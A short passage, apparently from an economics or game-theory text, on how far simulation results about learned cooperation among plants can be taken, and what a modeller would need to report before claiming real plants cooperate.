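These results support the claim that cooperation can be an equilibrium and that this learning rule can find it. They don't show that real plants have a 60 per cent chance of cooperating. To claim that, the modeller would need evidence that the plants learn by a similar rule from similar starting beliefs, and would have to state how long a period lasts and what costs the plants incur while they learn. If the plants use software, the modeller should report the program's discount factor separately from its owner's and explain why the owner would choose that program.
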